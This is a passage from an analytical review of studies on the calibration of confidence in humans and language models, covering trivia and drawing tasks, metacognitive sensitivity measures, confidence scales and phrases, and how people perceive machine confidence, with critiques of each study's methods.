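| University trivia: 30 two-choice questions | March 2025 | 110 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5, 100 runs each | 50–100% |

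Bard was the earlier name of Google's Gemini chatbot. The researchers wrote the trivia questions so that the answers would be hard to look up. One popular question was whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024 (69 did). The university questions used unpublished facts about one American university, such as whether its women's basketball team had better grades than its men's team.

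People and models rated their confidence in each answer, and after the last answer estimated how many they had got right. In the drawing game and both trivia studies, they also predicted their score before starting, after a short practice round with feedback. The calibration error in the next table is the absolute difference between each person's or model run's estimated and actual scores, averaged over the group. Football figures are percentages of games, and the others are numbers of answers.

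| Task | Who | Right | Predicted before | Estimated after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football (%) | People | 60.6 | – | 58.7 | – | 15.7 |
| | ChatGPT | 66.4 | – | 67.1 | – | 9.4 |
| | Bard | 56.7 | – | 65.7 | – | 11.2 |
| Oscars (of 9) | People | 3.65 | – | 4.29 | – | 1.66 |
| | ChatGPT | 5.20 | – | 5.83 | – | 1.30 |
| | Gemini | 6.13 | – | 6.13 | – | 0.80 |
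| Drawings (of 20) | People | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 | 2.95 | 2.36 |
| | ChatGPT | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 | 1.47 | 3.67 |
| | Gemini | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 | 9.10 | 13.47 |
| Popular trivia (of 22) | People | 11.52 | 11.15 | 9.69 | 3.51 | 3.72 |
| | ChatGPT | 13.81 | 17.14 | 17.21 | 3.39 | 3.42 |
| | Gemini | 9.82 | 14.76 | 16.47 | 4.94 | 6.65 |
| | Sonnet | 16.16 | 14.11 | 15.06 | 2.15 | 1.44 |
| | Haiku | 13.16 | 14.76 | 13.69 | 2.50 | 2.07 |
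| University trivia (of 30) | People | 15.45 | 17.96 | 16.72 | 4.84 | 4.28 |
| | ChatGPT | 16.30 | 22.69 | 22.92 | 6.39 | 6.62 |
| | Gemini | 16.68 | 17.75 | 20.24 | 1.57 | 3.58 |
| | Sonnet | 19.28 | 18.94 | 20.26 | 1.08 | 1.50 |
| | Haiku | 14.10 | 18.04 | 17.48 | 3.98 | 3.64 |

Cash and colleagues report 24 comparisons of calibration error between a model and people. The model did better in 13, about the same in four and worse in seven. Both Claude models did better than people in all of their comparisons, while ChatGPT and Gemini did better in some and worse in others.

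A low calibration error doesn't require much self-knowledge, though. Sonnet predicted it would get about 64% right on the popular trivia and 63% on the university trivia, and it got 73% and 64%. ChatGPT predicted 78% and 76%, and got 63% and 54%. Each model may have predicted about the same score for any quiz, and Sonnet's usual prediction happened to be closer to its scores. People could also have done well with a fixed guess. They scored barely above chance on the popular trivia, so someone who always predicted 11 out of 22 would have been off by about 1.8 questions on average, half the error of people's actual predictions.

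### Before and after the task

In the drawing game, Gemini predicted that it would recognise ten of 20 sketches, recognised fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had recognised more than 14. At that success rate, it probably got all five practice drawings wrong in most runs before making its prediction. ChatGPT played as well as people did and made almost the same prediction as them, but afterwards its estimate rose by nearly three sketches, while people's fell slightly.

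People's average estimate in this game fell by only 0.23 sketches, but their average error fell by 0.59. A small shift by the whole group can't reduce the error that much, so many people must have moved their estimates towards their own scores, some up and some down. This is good evidence that they learned something from playing.

The trivia results are less clear. Both Claude models had smaller errors after the popular trivia than before it, and Haiku's error shrank again in the university study. People's errors did not improve on the popular trivia, and their improvement on the university trivia was small enough that it could be chance. These results don't fit well with Bittel's claim in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a university news article about the research, that only people seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards. After the popular trivia, people's average estimate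 was 9.69, lower than the 11 they could expect from guessing. They may have counted the questions they felt they knew and forgotten that half of their guesses would also be right.

People and models each tended to revise their estimates in a consistent direction. People and Haiku lowered theirs in every study where they gave both an initial and a revised estimate, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet raised theirs. Sonnet raised its estimate by about one question, which reduced its error on the popular trivia, where its prediction had been too low, but increased its error on the university trivia, where its prediction had been about right. A consistent tendency to raise or lower estimates could therefore look like learning in one study and a failure to learn in another. A better test of learning would be whether the people or runs with the worst scores lowered their estimates the most.

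Cash and colleagues suggest that people improve because they can draw on their experience of doing the task, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that chatbots lack such cues. The drawing game fits that explanation, since people usually notice whether they have recognised a sketch. The trivia questions don't test it well, because people who guess on nearly every question have little experience of success or failure to learn from.

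### A hundred runs are not a hundred people

Cash and colleagues analysed each chatbot run as a separate participant. Unlike the 110 people, who have different histories, the 100 runs of ChatGPT-4o come from the same network and differ mainly through random word choices. The researchers acknowledge that the runs are not fully independent and that this may bias the statistics.

Asking Gemini the same 22 popular trivia questions 100 times makes its average very precise for those questions, but gives almost no information about how it would do on others. The study's figures suggest that this problem is serious. Gemini got 45% of the questions right. If it had had an independent 45% chance on every question in every run, its scores would have had a standard deviation of about 2.3 questions. The actual figure was 1.06, so Gemini must have got many of the same questions right, and the same ones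 wrong, in run after run. The study reports that Gemini did significantly worse than people, and its score was also below chance, but a score of about ten would be unremarkable for 22 independent guesses.

The lack of variation between runs also inflates effect sizes. On the university trivia, ChatGPT overestimated its score by 6.4 questions and people overestimated theirs by 2.5, so ChatGPT's error was about two and a half times as large. The usual effect size divides the average error by its standard deviation:

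ChatGPT: 6.39 / 1.95 = 3.28

People: 2.51 / 5.6 = 0.45

By this measure, ChatGPT's overconfidence looks seven times as large as people's. Most of the difference comes from the denominator, because people's errors varied almost three times as much as errors across ChatGPT's runs. The plain number of questions is more informative for comparing the two.

Average bias can also hide individual errors. On the popular trivia, people's average prediction was within half a question of their average score, while ChatGPT's was over three questions too high. Yet their calibration errors were almost the same, at 3.51 for people and 3.39 for ChatGPT. Many of people's overestimates and underestimates cancelled out in the average, whereas most of ChatGPT's errors were overestimates.

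Someone who knew ChatGPT's bias could subtract three from its prediction on a similar quiz and usually get closer to the truth. No single correction would help with people, since some were too confident and others not confident enough. But averaging many people's estimates can cancel out their errors, while averaging 100 answers from the same chatbot would not remove a bias that nearly every run shares.

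The large number of runs supports claims about a particular version of a chatbot on a particular set of questions. But no study tested more than four models, which is a small sample for claims about language models in general.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Cash and colleagues calculated AUROC2, the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one, in two ways. They pooled the ratings of everyone in a group to get the sample-level figure. They also calculated AUROC2 separately for each person or run and averaged the results to get the participant-level figure. The table gives the sample-level figure first.

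| Task | People | ChatGPT | Bard/Gemini | Sonnet | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.52 / 0.62 | 0.55 / 0.61 | 0.60 / 0.62 | – | – |
| Oscars | 0.58 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.58 / 0.63 | – | – |
| Drawings | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.83 | – | – |
| Popular trivia | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.48 / 0.57 |
| University trivia | 0.52 / 0.57 | 0.54 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.52 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.53 |

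Pooling different people's ratings lowers their AUROC2 if they use the confidence scale differently. Suppose one person says 90% when right and 80% when wrong, and another says 60% when right and 50% when wrong. Each has a perfect AUROC2 of 1. But if both get half their answers right, the pooled figure is only 0.75, because the second person's right answers have lower confidence than the first person's wrong ones. Runs of one chatbot differ less in how they use the scale, so pooling usually lowers their AUROC2 less. On the university trivia, people did as well as Sonnet when pooled and better when scored individually.

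The individual figures may be too high, however. If someone's ratings carried no information, luck alone would give an AUROC2 based on about 15 football games a standard deviation of roughly 0.16. The 502 people's values had a standard deviation of only 0.11, although real differences between people should have increased it. This may be because Cash and colleagues used a software package called pROC, which by default infers from the data whether high or low ratings go with right answers, so a value of 0.4 can come out as 0.6. With that setting, people who rated at random would average about 0.63, and all three football averages are 0.61 or 0.62. If the researchers left the setting on, the individual football figures are almost no evidence of sensitivity, and the Oscars and trivia figures are also inflated.

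Differences in accuracy also make these scores hard to compare. Sonnet's pooled AUROC2 of 0.65 on the popular trivia looks much better than people's 0.50, but Sonnet got 73% right and people got 52%. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, an ideal observer could reach about 0.70 with Sonnet's accuracy and only about 0.52 with people's. People had almost no knowledge to monitor, so the comparison can't show that they are worse at monitoring it. Gemini's 0.62 is above the theoretical maximum for a system that scores at or below chance, which again suggests that a few of the 22 questions strongly influenced the results.

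The drawing game is the fairest test of ChatGPT against people because both got about 62% right. The pooled figure was 0.79 for people and 0.76 for ChatGPT, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were also slightly ahead on the individual figures. So ChatGPT's ratings of single sketches were about as informative as people's, even though its estimate of its total score was far too high. Gemini's 0.74 is less certain because it is based on only about 28 correct guesses out of 600, and its individual average leaves out 11 runs in which it got nothing right.

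People and chatbots were often overconfident on the same items. In the drawing game, the correlation between people's and ChatGPT's overconfidence across the 20 words was 0.91. In the university study, people's correlations with the four models were between 0.51 and 0.67, but on the popular trivia they were close to zero. The positive correlations could arise even if people and models judge their confidence differently. Two respondents who find the same sketches hard will tend to be overconfident on them, even if each gives similar ratings to all the sketches. People and ChatGPT did tend to find the same words hard, with a correlation of 0.87 between their accuracies.

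### Two comparisons that favour people

Other research has been more favourable to people. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* compared people with GPT-4 on several task formats. GPT-4 was more accurate in every format, but people's confidence followed changes in their accuracy more closely, and their metacognitive sensitivity and efficiency were higher and more stable. This suggests that some models' higher accuracy in the trivia studies may have hidden a weakness in how they judge their own answers. However, the study tested only one old model.

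In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) held live quiz matches between 17 teams of experienced players and three models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral-7B. A moderator read out clues that became easier, and either side could buzz in to answer at any point. Buzzing early showed confidence but risked a penalty for a wrong answer. The best quarter of the human teams buzzed correctly at over twice the rate of the best model, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o buzzed incorrectly much more often than people did. Sung and colleagues conclude that people are generally better calibrated.

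Two features of the matches worked against the models. Writers composed the 243 questions using an interface that showed GPT-3.5's guesses, and their instructions encouraged clues that made it confidently wrong. If some of the same clues misled GPT-4, the questions would exaggerate how overconfident it is in general. The researchers also determined when each model buzzed by setting a cut-off for its token-probability confidence, using results from older questions that didn't contain such clues. That cut-off may have been too low for these questions, so some of the early wrong buzzes may reflect the cut-off more than the model's confidence.

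The study's own score for models, CalScore, also mixes calibration with accuracy. For each clue, it calculates:

(1 − h) × g × c

Here h is the share of human teams that have already answered correctly, g is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the model's confidence. The researchers average this over the clues, rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, and subtract it from 1 to get an error score. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, the expected value of g × c is 0.6c − 0.4c = 0.2c, which is highest when c is 1. The model would therefore get its best score by reporting complete certainty, and a worse score by accurately reporting 60%.

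### Do models respond to difficulty as people do?

People's confidence changes too little when questions get harder, and some models' confidence changes even less. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on multiple-choice science questions at high-school, college and expert level. They gave the models ten questions at a time, as in Moore and Healy's quizzes, and compared the results with the human data from those quizzes. The original quiz questions were not available, so people and models answered different questions.

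Xu and colleagues asked for confidence in several ways, and the method made a large difference. One can roughly estimate how much GPT-4o's confidence rose for each point of accuracy from their results on an easy subject (college biology, about 95% right) and a hard one (expert chemistry, 35% to 39% right), assuming that GPT-4o was overconfident throughout the hard set. The human figures come from Moore and Healy's easy and hard quizzes and from Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's untrained group.

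| How confidence was reported | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| For each question, with the answer | about 0.2 | 0.37 |
| For the whole set, after answering | about 0.45 | 0.88 |
| For the whole set, without answering | about 0.7 | – |

A value of 1 would mean that confidence rises as much as accuracy does. GPT-4o's confidence was less responsive to accuracy than people's in both formats that allow a comparison. But people also do much worse when they rate single questions than when they estimate their score for a whole quiz, so comparing a model's ratings of single questions with people's estimates for a whole quiz would exaggerate the gap. The questions and ranges of difficulty also differed, so the table gives only a rough idea of the gap's size.

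The last row describes Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, a method Xu and colleagues propose. The model estimates how many of ten questions it could answer correctly, then answers them in a separate prompt. Averaged over nine combinations of subject and level, this reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error from 23 to 13 percentage points and Claude's from 33 to 14. (The paper's summary column seems to swap the two models, attributing Claude's 58% reduction to GPT-4o.) On easy questions, the method sometimes made the models underconfident. The results fit those of Cash and colleagues, whose ChatGPT and Gemini runs were usually more overconfident after a task than before it.

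All three of these models are now obsolete, and later ones respond to difficulty much better. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models but no people. Five were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and six were ordinary chat models. Across all question sets, average confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%.

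One of the tests, LifeEval, measures difficulty precisely. The researchers give a model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and the model guesses the age at which they will die. It also gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the real probability by adding up the chances of death at each age in that range, using official American life tables. Narrowing the range from 20 years to 1 makes the task much harder without otherwise changing it.

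The models were overconfident for the one-year range, where their average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. They were underconfident for the 20-year range, where the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. People show the same hard-easy effect. Luck can't have caused the models' result, because the researchers scored each guess by its real probability, not by whether one person happened to die at that age.

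The average combines chat models and reasoning models, which performed very differently. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grows as the task gets harder. On their measure, 0 means confidence falls roughly in step with the chance of being right, and 1 means it hardly falls at all. The chat models averaged 0.73 and the reasoning models 0.17. The reasoning models' average confidence was 53.5%, and the real probability was 54.2%. They may have done so well partly because the life tables were in their training data, and other tasks may not allow such a direct calculation. The researchers didn't give people the same questions, so the study can't show whether these models now adjust to difficulty better than people do.

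### Confidence that changes with a role

A model's stated confidence can also depend on the persona it is given. Xu and colleagues told the models to answer as an expert in the subject, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. All three gave higher confidence as an expert and lower confidence as a layperson, but their accuracy hardly changed.

The study then varied the race, gender and age of the role. Llama and Claude were underconfident in every such role and reported lower confidence when playing a woman than when playing a man, again with little change in accuracy. They were also less confident when playing someone aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than someone aged 25 to 55. GPT-4o's confidence varied much less. The paper contradicts itself about Asian roles, describing them as more confident in one passage and less confident in another.

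These results count against using role-playing models in place of human participants. They are less clear evidence of how well a model judges its own answers. A model playing a layperson may state how many questions a layperson would get right, while still answering them as well as it can. Its stated confidence would then suit the character but misrepresent the model's own accuracy. Researchers who want a self-report therefore have to ask the model about its own answers. An instruction such as "you are an expert physician", which many users add hoping for better answers, could raise the stated confidence without making the answers more reliable.

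### What is known about newer models

There is very little evidence comparing people with models from 2026. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, but its human baseline is a single volunteer, who answered all 200 four-choice questions with internet access and one minute for each. A quarter of the questions were meant to be unknowable, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day.

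Opus and Gemini had slightly better Brier scores than the volunteer, which the researchers take as a sign that leading models can match or exceed the human baseline. But Brier scores also reward accuracy. The improvement over the outcome variance, the part that depends only on accuracy, shows how much the individual ratings add:

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Outcome variance | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
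| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |

By this measure, the volunteer's ratings were the most useful of the three. The volunteer also had the lowest expected calibration error of all, at 0.053. One volunteer's results can't show how people in general compare with these models, because another volunteer might have done much better or worse.

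Model size and training also mattered a lot, and a recent model from a well-known developer can still give poor confidence judgements. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a Brier score of 0.367, about twice the 0.1875 that a respondent would get by guessing at random and always reporting 25% confidence.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested five OpenAI models on made-up patient descriptions but did not test people. Each model decided whether a patient more likely had an Alzheimer-type disorder or cognitive problems due to depression. The 45 descriptions varied in how strongly the evidence favored one diagnosis and whether some of it was missing or conflicting. Each description appeared in three prompt formats, making 135 trials, 108 of which had a defined correct answer.

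| Model | Accuracy | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 94.4% | 0.873 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 96.3% | 0.786 |
| gpt-5-nano | 71.3% | 0.644 |
| gpt-5 | 94.4% | 0.919 |
| gpt-5.5 | 100% | undefined |

Nazzal concludes that a stronger model's confidence isn't necessarily more informative. The ranking is weak evidence for this, because three of the four AUROC2 values depend on only four to six wrong answers, and some of those may be for the same description in different formats. The correct answers also came from Nazzal's own weighting of the symptoms, not from doctors' diagnoses.

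gpt-4.1-nano's confidence fell when the description left out important information, but hardly changed when the evidence conflicted. On moderately strong Alzheimer-type cases with conflicting evidence, it was right on four of nine trials, and its average confidence was 73%. Doctors might make the same mistake, but nobody can tell without their answers.

The newest model in the study, gpt-5.5, made no mistakes. Its average confidence was only 79%, so it was underconfident on these cases, but the study could not test whether it was less confident when it was wrong. Future comparisons with people will often have the same problem. Questions that people get wrong often enough to study may be too easy for a current model, and those the model gets wrong may be so hard that people can only guess, as happened with the trivia in Cash and colleagues' studies.

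Don Moore, a co-author of both the 2008 quiz study and the LifeEval study, has two further comparisons under way. He listed both on a website where researchers collect forecasts of a study's results before releasing them, and neither listing gives any results yet. Moore (2026), in *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, asks people and models to spread their belief over a range of possible answers. The measure is the average distance of this distribution from its own mean:

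mean absolute deviation = Σ (probability of each value) × |value − mean|

Suppose the values 1, 2 and 3 occur equally often, which gives a deviation of 0.67. If someone assigns them probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, those probabilities have a deviation of 0.2, so the person is too certain. Comparing the deviations doesn't require counting right and wrong answers, so it would still work for a model that rarely makes mistakes.

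In the other study, listed on the Social Science Prediction Platform as *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, people and models guess how others answered a survey, as in the game show *Family Feud*. They then estimate their own score and other participants' scores, which should separate overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. The platform gives 30 November 2026 as the closing date for forecasts.

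## Does "90% sure" mean the same from a person and from a model?

A person and a model often mean different things by "90% sure", even when they use the same scale. The person may have judged that particular answer, while the model may say "90%" about nearly everything. Phrases such as "very likely" are even less precise, and listeners may interpret the same report differently depending on whether they think a person or a machine gave it. Comparisons like those of Cash and colleagues use the reported confidence as given, so these differences can affect their results.

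### Numbers

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) studied how six recent models use confidence scales. The models answered 3,136 questions from three sets: multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU), school maths problems (GSM8K) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They rated their confidence in each answer with a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

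Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three favourites made up 78% to 92% of its reports.

| Model | Favourite number | Share of reports | Right when it gave that number | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 79% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 76% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 78% |
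| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 68% |

When Gemini 3.1 Pro gives a confidence of "100", its answer is about as likely to be right as its answer to any other question, so the rating gives almost no information about that answer.

People also mostly give multiples of five or ten when asked for a percentage, and Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that "50%" often means "I have no idea". Rounding to the nearest ten changes a report by at most five points, so it does little harm by itself. Using one number for answers with very different chances of being right matters more, and people do this too. When GPT-5.2 gave 95, its most common answer, it was right as often as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's untrained participants were when they said they were certain, but it gave 95 almost twice as often as they said they were certain. The questions and scales were different, so the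 comparison is rough.

When Dai and Wang then changed the scale from 0–100 to 0–20, every model's M-ratio rose modestly. GPT-5.2 went from 0.92 to 0.95 and LLaMA-4-Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. A 0–5 scale gave the lowest sensitivity for every model. Dai and Wang contrast this with research on people, which they say favours five to seven categories, but that research was about rating scales in general, not confidence in answers.

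They also raised the bottom of the scale to 60, so that 60 meant "no confidence at all". A report of 50 on the old scale should then become 80, and a report of 90 should become 96. But the models' reports stayed clustered near the top, and the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's reports covered only 3% of the new range. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, between 58% and 68% of reports were still multiples of five, although only 7 of the 36 allowed numbers are. Up to 21% of a model's reports fell well outside that scale.

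Dai and Wang suggest that models tend to report round numbers because these are common in the text they were trained on. As evidence, they show that when a model is about to write its confidence, it assigns most of the probability to multiples of five. But the model's reports come from those same probabilities, so the two would match whatever caused the tendency towards round numbers.

### How far to trust the scale results

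The M-ratios in this study can't be compared with human ones because Dai and Wang calculate d′ from the confidence ratings. Much the same problem invalidated Cacioli's first M-ratios. GPT-5.2's M-ratio of 0.92 is therefore not evidence that the model judges its answers better than a typical person, whose M-ratio is about 0.8.

The effect of changing the scale is also uncertain. To calculate sensitivity, Dai and Wang split the reports into high and low at a fixed cutoff, such as nine tenths of the way up the scale. Only a 10 is above that cutoff on the 0–10 scale, while anything from 91 up is above it on the 0–100 scale. When the scale starts at 60, a report of 95 falls below the cutoff and counts as low instead of high. Some of the differences between scales may come from where the cutoff falls.

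The calibration results have a similar weakness. With reports grouped into intervals of equal width, GPT-5.2's expected calibration error on the MMLU questions fell from 0.082 on the 0–100 scale to 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. With equal numbers of reports in each group, it fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. Most of the apparent improvement therefore depended on how the reports were grouped.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent with each other. If Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 as its confidence on 68% of questions, and was right on 79% of those and 78% overall, its AUROC2 can't be much above 0.6 even if its confidence ranked all its other answers perfectly, but Dai and Wang report 0.79. Also, for all six models, accuracy at the model's most frequent confidence rating is exactly four percentage points lower on GSM8K than on MMLU, and exactly four points lower again on TruthfulQA. That would be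 a remarkable coincidence in independent measurements. I would not rely on the exact numbers until someone else has reproduced them.

The evidence for the clustering itself is stronger, because *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* also found it, in a more extreme form, in smaller chat models.

### Words

Researchers find out what a phrase such as "very likely" means to people by asking them to turn it into a number. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined several such studies into a table of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. On a scale from 0 to 1, people put "almost certain" at 0.92, "very likely" at 0.85, "likely" at 0.66, "possible" at 0.46 and "unlikely" at 0.20.

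These averages hide a lot of disagreement. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) note in *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models* that individuals read the same phrase differently, and that some phrases are vaguer than others. For example, people disagree more about the probability meant by "perhaps" than by "almost no chance".

Two studies seem to disagree about whether language models share these meanings. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, found that most do. They showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely the speaker thought the event was, in steps of five from 0 to 100. The sentences used 14 phrases for uncertainty and were about things a reader couldn't check. Ten models did the same task.

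The researchers scored each response by the share of people who had given exactly that number for that phrase. Always giving the most popular number would score 27.6%. Individual people averaged 17.6%, and seven of the ten models did better than that, with Gemini highest at 25.4%. A model that sticks close to the typical reading will beat most individuals, because each person reads the phrases differently, and the models' responses varied much less than people's. Their higher scores therefore don't show that they understand the phrases better than people do.

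Duan and colleagues, who presented their study at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found large differences instead. They told models to include phrases from their list when answering questions, and then worked out what number each phrase should stand for, given how often the answers were right. Each answer gets a confidence c, which is the average value of the phrases in it. The method chooses the values that make this penalty as small as possible on average:

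penalty = −z × log(c) − (1 − z) × log(1 − c)

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a phrase appears alone in ten answers and six are right, its best value is 0.6. A further term keeps the values of similar phrases close together, because some phrases are rare. For GPT-4o on science questions, the results included:

| Phrase | People's reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
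|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The first column shows what people take a phrase to mean, while the second depends on how often GPT-4o was right when it used the phrase. Belem and colleagues also tested GPT-4o's interpretations of such phrases, and on average they were within about six points of people's. A model can interpret "very likely" as about 85% and still use it for answers that are usually wrong.

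People can make the same mistake. They read "certain" as 0.96, well above the accuracy of the untrained participants' "certain" answers. If Duan and colleagues had fitted values to people's own answers, those values would probably also have differed from how people read the phrases. To show that models use the phrases differently from people, researchers would need to have people answer the same questions with the same list of phrases.

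The fitted values may not be probabilities either. The lowest in the published comparison is exactly 0 and the highest exactly 1, which suggests that the researchers rescaled the values to fill that range. In that case, the 0.36 for "very likely" would mean only that answers with that phrase were less accurate than answers with "I think". The instruction to use phrases from a list could also have led GPT-4o to hedge where it otherwise wouldn't have.

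People's readings of the models' confidence phrases still separated right from wrong answers better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths problems, where the AUROC was 0.41, meaning that its wrong answers tended to have more confident phrases than its right ones.

Belem and colleagues did find one clear difference between how models and people read phrases such as "possible". When the sentence was about a known fact, the models' own knowledge affected their reading of what the speaker believed. Six of the better models gave numbers averaging 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones, a much larger gap than people showed. For "possible", the paper reports a gap of 49.5 points. A model summarising someone else's uncertain claim might therefore make it sound stronger or weaker depending on whether the claim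 matches the model's own knowledge.

### Response styles

A respondent who always reports the same confidence reveals nothing about which answers are right. Personality tests guard against this by checking for suspicious patterns, such as agreeing with nearly every flattering statement, before anyone interprets the scores. Cacioli's *Before You Interpret the Profile* applies the idea to 20 language models and 524 test items. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it was right.

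The main indices are simple proportions:

- L is the share of wrong answers that the model keeps.
- K is the share of wrong answers that it bets on.
- Fp is the share of right answers that it withdraws.
- F is the share of answers it withdraws on items where at least 85% of the models kept theirs.
- RBS is the share of right answers withdrawn minus the share of wrong answers withdrawn. A positive value means that the model tends to withdraw the wrong ones less.

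Cacioli treats a model's reports as uninterpretable if L is at least 0.95, if F or Fp is at least 0.5, or if RBS is above zero. Four models met at least one of these conditions. As a separate check, Cacioli calculated the correlation between keeping an answer and its being right:

| Flagged model | Reason | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | High F and Fp, positive RBS | −0.80 |
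| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High L, positive RBS | 0.00 |
| Gemma 1B | Positive RBS | −0.03 |
| Qwen 80B Think | High L | 0.05 |

The other 16 models had an average correlation of 0.18, and the correlation was statistically reliable in 14 of them. So most of the models that passed still had only a weak tendency to keep their right answers and withdraw their wrong ones.

DeepSeek-R1 differed from the other three models in that it withdrew 95% of its right answers and only about 8% of its wrong ones. Reversing its decisions would give a better guide to correctness than any other model in the study provided. Its choices were therefore highly informative, contrary to Cacioli's general conclusion about the flagged group. The model may have misunderstood the options, or something may have gone wrong in recording its choices. The published counts of its combined choices cover only 248 of the 524 items, which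 makes the cause harder to determine.

The screening tests only whether a model's choices to keep, withdraw or bet on its answers carry information about which answers are right. One objection is that these choices follow decision rules acquired in training, so it makes no sense to ask whether they are valid as self-reports. Cacioli accepts that they are trained policies but replies that the screening doesn't depend on introspection. A random number generator that said "keep" 95% of the time would fail for the same reason as a model that did so.

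That reply works for someone deciding whether to use a model's confidence, but it is less helpful to someone studying how well the model can assess its own answers. Suppose every answer a model gives has at least a 60% chance of being right, and withdrawing a right answer is penalized as heavily as keeping a wrong one. The model should then keep everything, which gives it an L of 1. It might still be very good at identifying which answers were the 60% ones, and a percentage rating could reveal this, but the choice to keep or withdraw each answer couldn't.

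The screening also misses some uninformative respondents. Cacioli simulated a respondent that kept 80% of its answers at random, and it passed. Cacioli calls the work a derivation study, meaning that it uses one sample to propose cut-offs that others must test on new models. A comparison of models with people should screen the people too, since some participants give nearly the same rating every time.

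### What listeners hear

Listeners might treat "90%" from a person and "90%" from a model differently, even if both used it in the same way. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on how people judge the confidence of others. In the first, 113 people watched another agent decide which of two noisy images contained a striped pattern, then rated how confident the agent had seemed, from 0 to 100. The researchers sometimes described the agent as a person and sometimes as a robot, but the same rules generated its behaviour in both cases.

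People rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. They also rated both agents as more confident when they answered faster. The difference remained when the researchers called the machine "a computer algorithm" and showed no picture of it (57 against 48). It was smaller when the agents judged which of two countries had more people (63 against 59), and there was no overall difference when the agents judged the emotions on faces.

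Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people see machines as more confident on some tasks because they expect machines to be good at them. To test this, they showed people two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The two then performed equally well, but people still rated the first as more confident (59 versus 55). This is good evidence that expectations about accuracy affect how confident an agent seems, though the effect was small.

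In another experiment, people were more willing to change their own answer after advice from an algorithm than from a person. None of these agents was a language model, and none stated its confidence, so it is still an open question whether people trust a chatbot's "90%" more than a person's.

People often have to infer a chatbot's confidence from its explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a small version of GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' token-probability confidence, which the participants never saw.

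| Model | AUC of token-probability confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

These results are for the models' ordinary explanations, which gave people little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. This may be partly because the researchers selected questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM2 50%. Someone who knew roughly how well these models usually perform could have overestimated their accuracy on these questions.

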